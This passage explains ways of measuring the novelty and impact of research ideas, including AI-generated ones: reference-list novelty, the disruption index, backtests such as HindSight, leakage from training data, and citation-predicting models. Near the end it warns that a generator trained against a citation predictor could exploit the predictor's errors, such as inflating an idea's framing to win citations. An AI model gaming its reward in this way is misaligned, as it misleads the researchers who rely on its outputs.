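The question about impact was the closest to a question about significance, and its scores predicted citations somewhat better than the quality scores did. Reviewers' confidence scores predicted citations best, which is surprising because that question was about the reviewer's own knowledge. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which readers also cite more. Reviewers may also feel more confident about popular topics because they know them best, and papers on those topics have more researchers who could cite them.

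### Measuring novelty from reference lists

Publication data can also provide a measure of novelty that needs no judges. Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of references in a list, noted which two journals the pair came from, and counted how often that pair of journals occurred across all papers that year. To find out how often it would occur by chance, they had a computer repeatedly shuffle the citations between papers while keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. Each pair of journals then received a score:

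z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) ÷ standard deviation after shuffling

A positive z means that authors cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict, and a negative z means less often. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Every paper therefore has a list of z values, which Uzzi et al. summarise with two numbers. The median shows how conventional the paper's typical combination is, and the 10th percentile shows whether the paper also contains unusual ones. Suppose the discharge-summary study cites ten journals, eight in medicine and two in AI. They form 45 pairs, of which 28 are purely medical, 1 is purely AI and 16 are mixed. If only the mixed pairs are rarer than expected by chance, the 10th percentile is negative and the median is positive. The study then counts as mostly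 conventional medical research with some unusual combinations.

Papers of this kind were most likely to become "hits", which Uzzi et al. define as the 5% of papers with the most citations after eight years.

| Share of papers that became hits | Some unusual combinations | No unusual combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Typical combination highly conventional | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| Typical combination less conventional | 5.3% | 2.1% |

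This doesn't show that adding an unusual reference makes a paper successful, because good researchers may simply read more widely. A reference list is also a poor record of where an idea came from, because authors often complete it after the study and may add papers to please reviewers. The measure also misses new methods that draw on familiar combinations, as did the count of new keyword pairs in the endocrine grant competition.

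### Novel papers are recognised late

In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) summarise a study they published in full the following year. They tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles from 2001 for 14 years. They counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, which is a stricter standard than citing a rare combination. They gave new pairs more weight when the journals had little in common. Only 11% of papers cited any new pair, and the team called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

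Fourteen years after publication, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than ordinary papers of being among the most cited 1% in their field. They were less likely to be in that group during the first three years and moved ahead only from the fourth. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. Highly novel papers also appeared in less prominent journals, whose impact factors (a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent articles) were on average 18% lower than those of journals publishing comparable papers.

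Many evaluations count citations for only two or three years and will therefore undervalue novel ideas. Counting citations only within a paper's own field may also undervalue them, since Wang and colleagues found that novel papers were more likely to become highly cited in other fields but not necessarily in their own. If the discharge-summary method proved most useful for checking legal contracts, a count restricted to medical journals would miss its success.

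The advantage is small for any single paper. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, 40% higher odds raise the chance to about 1.4%.

### The disruption index

A reference list describes what a paper combined, but not what it changed. Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) contrast such measures with disruption, which is about how far a paper comes to eclipse the work it builds on. If later authors cite the new paper without its sources, they apparently no longer need the sources. The index sorts later papers into three groups:

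disruption = (f − b) ÷ (f + b + r)

where f is the number of papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and r is the number that cite only the references. It runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose the discharge-summary study has one reference, Chain-of-Verification. Of five later papers, two cite only the study, one cites both, and two cite only Chain-of-Verification. The study's disruption is then (2 − 1) ÷ (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.2.

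Using data on 45 million papers, Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that average disruption fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they studied. Many readers took this as evidence that science was running out of bold ideas.

Holst and colleagues objected in 2024 that much of the decline came from missing data. Suppose the database has lost the study's reference list in the example. The paper that cites both then counts as citing only the study, and the two that cite only Chain-of-Verification are no longer counted. The index becomes (3 − 0) ÷ 3 = 1, the highest possible score. If missing references are more common among old papers than new ones, average disruption will seem to fall over time even if science hasn't changed. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a substantial decline remains after allowing for papers with missing references.

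Longer reference lists also lower the index. If one of the two papers that cited only the study had also cited Chain-of-Verification as a courtesy, the index would be (1 − 2) ÷ 5 = −0.2. That one citation would have changed the study from slightly disruptive to the opposite. The index is steadier with thousands of citing papers, but few ideas get that many. It is also a poor measure of significance, because a paper that makes an existing method ten times more useful may get a low score if everyone keeps citing the original.

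### Machine-written papers in peer review

In the best-known attempt to get a machine-written paper through peer review, Lu, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers generated by the AI Scientist to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, with the organisers' permission (*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, *Nature*, 2026). Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI but not which ones.

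One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as they had decided in advance to do with all three. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop on ideas that hadn't worked.

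People also chose what to submit, selecting the system's most promising outputs at each stage. They checked that the idea fitted the workshop, that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and that the formatting was right, but they didn't edit the papers. Because the papers were hand-picked, the success rate for everything the system wrote would presumably be lower than one in three. The sample was also only three papers. If each had the usual 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would be accepted about 22% of the time.

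Newer systems seem to do better, but mostly in evaluations by automated reviewers. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 72.1% of its system's papers met an automated reviewer's acceptance standard, and that their average scores were higher than those of papers accepted at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. The system started from accepted papers, whose ideas reviewers had already approved.

### Does anyone cite them?

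No one appears to have counted citations to papers that openly name a machine as their writer. The nearest evidence is about papers people wrote with AI help. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that these papers had fewer total citations than other papers, but this result depended on how recently the papers had been published. When it compared citations over equal periods after publication, neither group had a consistent advantage.

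*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) looked at papers containing words that language models overuse. Papers with these words had long received more citations than average, but this gap narrowed slightly in 2023. The narrowing might mean that AI-assisted papers were weaker, or just that they came out later in the year and had less time to be cited.

These studies can't show how readers react to machine authorship, because most readers of such papers probably didn't know AI had been used. They also provide little evidence about machine ideas, since a person may have had the idea and used a model only to improve the English.

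*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimated the impact of machine ideas from the citations of published papers on similar subjects. The estimated impact was 21% lower than that of human papers. But for human papers, the same method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with actual citations.

### Tracking follow-up work is an unblinded test

Even if someone did count the citations of openly machine-written papers, the count would reflect readers' attitudes to AI as well as the quality of the ideas. Readers can see who wrote a published paper on its first page, whereas the organisers of a blind trial can at least try to hide the author from the judges.

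The effect can grow over time, because researchers find papers through other papers' references. Suppose two papers are equally good, but readers are 20% less likely to cite the one by a machine. In the first year, the human paper receives 10 citations and the machine paper 8. If the human paper's total then grows by 50% a year and the machine paper's by 40%, they will have about 51 and 31 citations after five years, a gap of 39%.

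The bias could begin before publication. Leysen and colleagues found that AI reviewers marked down papers when told that AI had done all the work. They advise conferences that require disclosure to test whether the wording of the disclosure statement changes their decisions. A rejected paper may appear somewhere less visible and receive fewer citations for that reason too.

Funding and follow-up work are a bigger problem, because an idea that nobody tests produces no results. Suppose a hospital declines to try the discharge-summary check because a language model proposed it. Ten years later, the lack of follow-up studies will look the same as if researchers had thought the idea worthless.

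The bias can also favour machine ideas. Researchers may cite the first machine-written papers as curiosities, even if they have no use for the methods. If sceptical researchers pursue only the best machine ideas but a wider range of human ones, the machine ideas they pursue will succeed more often, even if machine and human ideas are equally good overall.

In a fairer test, people would carry out and write up both human and machine ideas, as in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, and the source of each idea would stay secret for several years after publication. Journals would have to agree to this, since many require authors to disclose AI use. The test would also need far more projects than that study, which had 19 human and 24 machine ideas. With samples of that size, and assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 in the base-10 logarithm of citations, one group would need about 2.7 times as many citations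 as the other for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

When a paper names a machine as its author, reading the papers that cite it is more useful than counting them. If another team used the method and reported whether it worked, their result is evidence about the idea, whatever they think of its author, but a mention in a list of AI-written papers is not.

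## Backtesting ideas against later papers

Citations take years to accumulate, and only published work gets any. Researchers can avoid the wait with a backtest, much as investors test trading strategies on old prices. They choose a past date, have a system generate ideas from papers published before it, and look for the same ideas in papers published afterwards.

### HindSight, step by step

In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) set a cutoff date of June 2023 and had the language model Llama 3.3 write 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For 100 of them, the model started from a published paper, retrieved related work from before June 2023, identified an open problem and proposed a method. For the other 100, it received only the topic's name. Jiang then collected 27,589 papers on these topics from June 2023 to December 2025 and scored each idea against them.

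1. A program called SPECTER2 turns the idea, and the title and abstract of each paper, into embeddings.
2. The 20 papers most similar to the idea become candidates, and those with a similarity of at least 0.96 (out of 1) count as matches.
3. Each match receives an impact score:

   impact = 0.6 × normalised citations + 0.4 × top venue

Normalised citations run from 0 for the least cited paper in the collection to 1 for the most cited. Top venue is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading AI conferences and 0 otherwise.
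4. The idea's score is the impact of its best match, or 0 if no paper matches.

Suppose citation counts in the collection run from 0 to 10,000, and an idea's three closest papers are these:

| Paper | Similarity | Citations | Top venue | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.972 | 500 | Yes | 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.43 |
| B | 0.965 | 3,000 | No | 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 |
| C | 0.955 | 8,000 | Yes | Not a match |

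The idea scores 0.43. Paper B has six times as many citations as paper A but less than half the impact. A conference paper with no citations gets 0.4, and a paper published elsewhere needs two-thirds of the highest citation count in the collection to get the same score.

Ideas generated with retrieval scored 0.297 on average, compared with 0.119 for ideas generated without it (p < 0.001). Most of this gap is because more of the retrieval-based ideas had a match (81%, compared with 42% of the others). Among ideas with a match, the averages were closer, at about 0.37 and 0.28.

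The median retrieval-based idea scored 0.403, about the score for matching a conference paper with very few citations relative to the rest of the collection. So the score mostly measures whether at least one similar paper appeared at a leading conference. That is more likely on a busy topic, where an idea has more matches. If a fifth of all papers appeared at these conferences, an idea with nine independent matches would have an 87% chance of matching at least one conference paper, compared with 49% for an idea with three.

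Jiang also had the language model Qwen3-32B rate the ideas. It gave ideas generated with and without retrieval almost the same overall score (7.44 and 7.40, p = 0.58), but rated those without retrieval as more novel. Among the retrieval-based ideas, rated novelty correlated negatively with the HindSight score (−0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite this result as a reason to distrust novelty ratings.

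### The generator may have read the later papers

A backtest is fair only if the generator had no access to information from after the cutoff date. Llama 3.3's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff. Jiang calls these six months a safety margin, but a safety margin requires training data that ends before the cutoff. Here, the model may have been trained on any paper that appeared in those six months.

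This problem affects the study's main success, an idea for an adapter that gives users more control over image generators. The idea matched *IP-Adapter*, a paper with 1,397 citations, at a similarity of 0.977. *IP-Adapter* came out in August 2023, two months after the cutoff but four months before the training data ended. The model could have produced the idea without remembering the paper, since similar adapters already existed, such as T2I-Adapter from February 2023. But we can't tell which happened, so the match is poor evidence of foresight.

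*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses the term "bridge" data for text written after the forecast date but before the end of training. Giving a model only old papers to read doesn't remove what it has already learned (*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, 2026). Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't work either, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which parts of their knowledge are too recent. Searches restricted by date can also return later material with the wrong date.

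Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so leakage doesn't obviously explain the gap between them. It might if starting from a particular paper helps the model recall the papers that followed it. A simple check would be to drop every match from before January 2024 and recalculate the scores, which would still leave two years of papers. The six limitations Jiang lists for the study don't include leakage.

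People who design a backtest can also leak later knowledge into it. Jiang kept only topics with at least 100 papers after the cutoff, which nobody could have known in June 2023. The best example in Mao's (2026) backtest of astronomy questions, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, has a similar problem. Working from papers published before 2021, a system generated a question that assumed a surprisingly low water measurement on the planet HD 209458 b was right. Before the test, someone who knew the later literature edited the question to ask whether the measurement was real or an artifact of the analysis. Three later studies found that it was an artifact.

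Mao also tried to measure leakage by having GPT-4.1 write questions from the literature up to 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. The model's training data ended in June 2024, so it could have included work published after the first three dates, but not most of the work published after the last. Later papers answered 14.7% of the questions from 2010 to 2020 and 16.0% of those from 2024, so leakage didn't visibly help. But with only 50 questions per date, the test could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The questions were also very broad, and in a related test only 5% named a particular astronomical object. Remembering a particular paper would help more with a specific idea, such as a new kind of adapter.

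### Matches, misses and novelty

Even without leakage, a negative correlation between novelty and the HindSight score would be unsurprising. An idea scores well if it resembles papers that many people went on to write, and the score doesn't depend on whether it also resembles papers from before the cutoff. The abstract of a well-known paper from May 2023 would probably score well, because its follow-ups would match it. An idea unlike anything else will usually match nothing and score 0. A judge that recognised novelty perfectly could therefore produce a negative correlation, so the −0.29 doesn't show that the judge was wrong. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" but considers it acceptable in a measure of whether ideas anticipate research trends.

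A match may also reflect only a shared topic. SPECTER2 gives AI texts similarities between about 0.91 and 0.98, so a threshold of 0.96 is less strict than it sounds. At 0.93, nearly every idea matched something. The main contribution of *IP-Adapter* is a mechanism that processes image features separately from text features. An idea for an adapter that mixed the two would share the paper's topic but miss its contribution. Similarly, the discharge-summary idea might match any paper about summarising hospital records, even one with no checking step.

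Zhong and colleagues also compared each of their human papers from 2026, part by part, with the five most similar ones. Depending on the field, 19% to 28% shared a problem with at least one of the five, but only 4% to 7% shared an approach. If researchers in one field so rarely arrive at the same approach, a method that finds a match for 81% of machine ideas is probably counting shared topics. Matching was also a poor guide to quality. Of the six models that wrote proposals for the study, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest reviewer ratings.

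A language model may be better than embeddings at deciding whether two ideas are the same. *PreScience* (2026) tested a model that compares the concepts in a generated contribution with those in the real one, and found that its judgments matched experts' preferences almost as well as the experts' preferences matched each other.

An idea that no later paper matches may be wrong, early or untried. Suppose a system had proposed the discharge-summary check in June 2023. The idea would score 0 if two hospitals tried it, found it useless and published nothing. It would also score 0 if a hospital took three years to approve the trial, or if nobody else thought of it. Only the failed trials would count against the idea. One of Mao's questions was about a planet's atmosphere. Astronomers couldn't observe it well enough until the James Webb Space Telescope was working, and the first relevant paper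 appeared in 2024.

In the blind review by Zhong and colleagues, half of the 96 machine proposals matched a 2026 paper. Reviewers gave the matched proposals a higher average score for expected success than the unmatched ones (54.2 and 46.6 out of 100), but rated the two groups almost the same overall (39.2 and 37.9). The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. The evidence for this conclusion is limited, because nobody carried out the proposals and reviewers may expect a familiar approach to succeed more often.

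### Models trained to predict impact

Later citations can also serve as training data. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., March 2026) presented Scientific Judge, a language model trained to pick which of two papers would receive more citations. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, June 2026) presented a smaller neural network that predicts how many citations a paper will receive.

| | Scientific Judge | MIRAI |
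|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations (720,341 pairs) | Citations, or a measure that gives more weight to citations from influential papers, one to five years after publication |
| What it sees | Titles and abstracts | Title, abstract and date |
| Test on later papers | 904 pairs from 2025 | Papers from early 2021 |
| Result | 83.1% of pairs correct | Correlation of 0.62 with five-year citations and 0.47 with the weighted measure |
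| Tested on the outcomes of unexecuted ideas? | No | No |

The Scientific Judge result is better than it may look. The model got credit only if it chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The same model scored 71.7% before training. But the test pairs were fairly easy, since one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other. The team counted citations in July 2026, about seven to nineteen months after publication, so the test measured early popularity.

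Abstracts often include results, which an untested idea doesn't have. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote papers as proposals with a question, motivation, method and experiment plan, then tested Scientific Judge on pairs of them. It picked the more cited paper 60.6% of the time and the one that reviewers preferred 51.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Tong and colleagues had reported 88.5% accuracy for Scientific Judge on pairs of papers with different review scores. The two studies used different pairs, so the missing results may explain only part of the drop.

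The proposals still came from finished papers. When Xin and colleagues tested Scientific Judge on 50 pairs of ideas, each with one from a human and one from a machine, it agreed with experts only 20% of the time. One version of the team's own model agreed 98% of the time, but it had been trained partly on pairs of human and machine ideas, so it may have learned to recognise machine writing.

MIRAI's correlation of 0.62 covers all fields together, so part of it could come from recognising subjects whose papers get many citations. Leakage may also have raised it, because MIRAI encodes abstracts with an embedding model built on Llama 3.1, whose training data ran well past 2021 and could reflect which topics later became popular.

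### Optimising ideas for predicted citations

A model that predicts citations can also be used to select a generator's ideas or train the generator. Li and Jacobson had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 32 ideas at a time, each combining an influential older paper with a recent one, and used MIRAI to pick the best. GPT-5.4 compared these picks with other ideas in 300 trials. It preferred MIRAI's picks to unselected ideas by 48% to 36%, with the rest tied, and rated them higher for significance but not for novelty or technical soundness. Against ideas that Haiku had picked, MIRAI's lost by 62% to 22%. GPT-5.4 may have preferred Haiku's picks partly because language models share tastes.

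Tong and colleagues also trained a generator to write ideas that Scientific Judge preferred. Three other language models chose its ideas over the untrained generator's in 81.5% of comparisons. But a generator trained using an ordinary language model as the judge, one with no citation training, won 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the citation data.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) argue in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that Scientific Judge may respond to popular topics or to the wording of results. They trained their own citation predictor on research goals paired with ideas, then used it to train a generator. The share of the generator's ideas that machine judges rated as impactful rose from 31% to 52%. But each goal in their data came from one paper and had only one idea, so their predictor could still learn which goals are popular.

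None of these teams carried out the ideas. Even if predicted citations really do rise, significance may rise much less. Suppose a predictor has a correlation of 0.6 with citations, citations have a correlation of 0.3 with significance, and the predictor has no other information about significance. Its correlation with significance is then 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The best of 32 ideas is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean on the predictor's scale, so choosing it gains

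2.07 × 0.6 ≈ 1.24 standard deviations in citations

2.07 × 0.18 ≈ 0.37 standard deviations in significance

A generator trained against the predictor may do worse still, because it can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Li and Jacobson stopped at 32 candidates partly because MIRAI might choose ideas for superficial features of their text if it had more candidates to compare. A generator might, for example, learn to present the discharge-summary check as a general framework for verifying AI agents, which could attract many more citations without preventing any more medication errors. Highly novel papers also tend to gain citations late, so training on early counts could teach a generator to avoid highly novel ideas.

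### Registering ideas before the papers exist

The surest way to prevent leakage is to generate the ideas now and wait. A good prospective test would work like this:

1. The organisers freeze the generator, including its model, instructions and collection of papers, so that no update can add later knowledge.
2. They register every idea it produces, together with the same number of ideas from researchers and some taken from older papers. The older ideas show how often an unoriginal idea gets a match.
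3. They publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change, but keep the ideas secret. Otherwise, someone might read an idea and write the paper that later counts as its match.
4. After several years, a search finds candidate papers for each idea. Experts who don't know where the idea came from decide whether the problem, mechanism and evaluation match. The organisers mix in papers found for other ideas to see how often the experts accept a false match.
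5. Researchers carry out a random sample of the unmatched ideas to find out how many were wrong and how many were merely untried.

Mao has started a test that meets some of these conditions. On 17 August 2026, Mao froze 200 astronomy questions, 50 from each of four generators, for scoring against papers from 2027 to 2030, which no generator could have had access to. But the questions are public, and the current plan is for a language model to judge the outcomes. In Mao's earlier tests, such a judge classified 74% of a sample of questions as taken up by later papers, but it also classified 20% as taken up when given papers found for a different question.

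Using experts won't help unless they have clearer rules. Two human annotators labelled 90 outcomes for Mao, deciding whether later papers had answered a question, partly addressed it, asked it again or ignored it. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.17. Annotators should agree more easily on narrower questions, such as "Does this paper check a draft by answering questions without looking at the draft?"

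A backtest also needs more ideas to detect smaller differences between generators. Fifty questions per generator are about enough to detect a difference between 15% and 39% in the share that later papers answer. Mao calculates that detecting a difference between 3.2% and 10% would require about 209 per group.

Mao's results won't be available until 2031, and today's generators will be obsolete by then. The results would be more useful if experts and machine judges also rated the ideas now, because comparing those ratings with the outcomes would show which judges were right.
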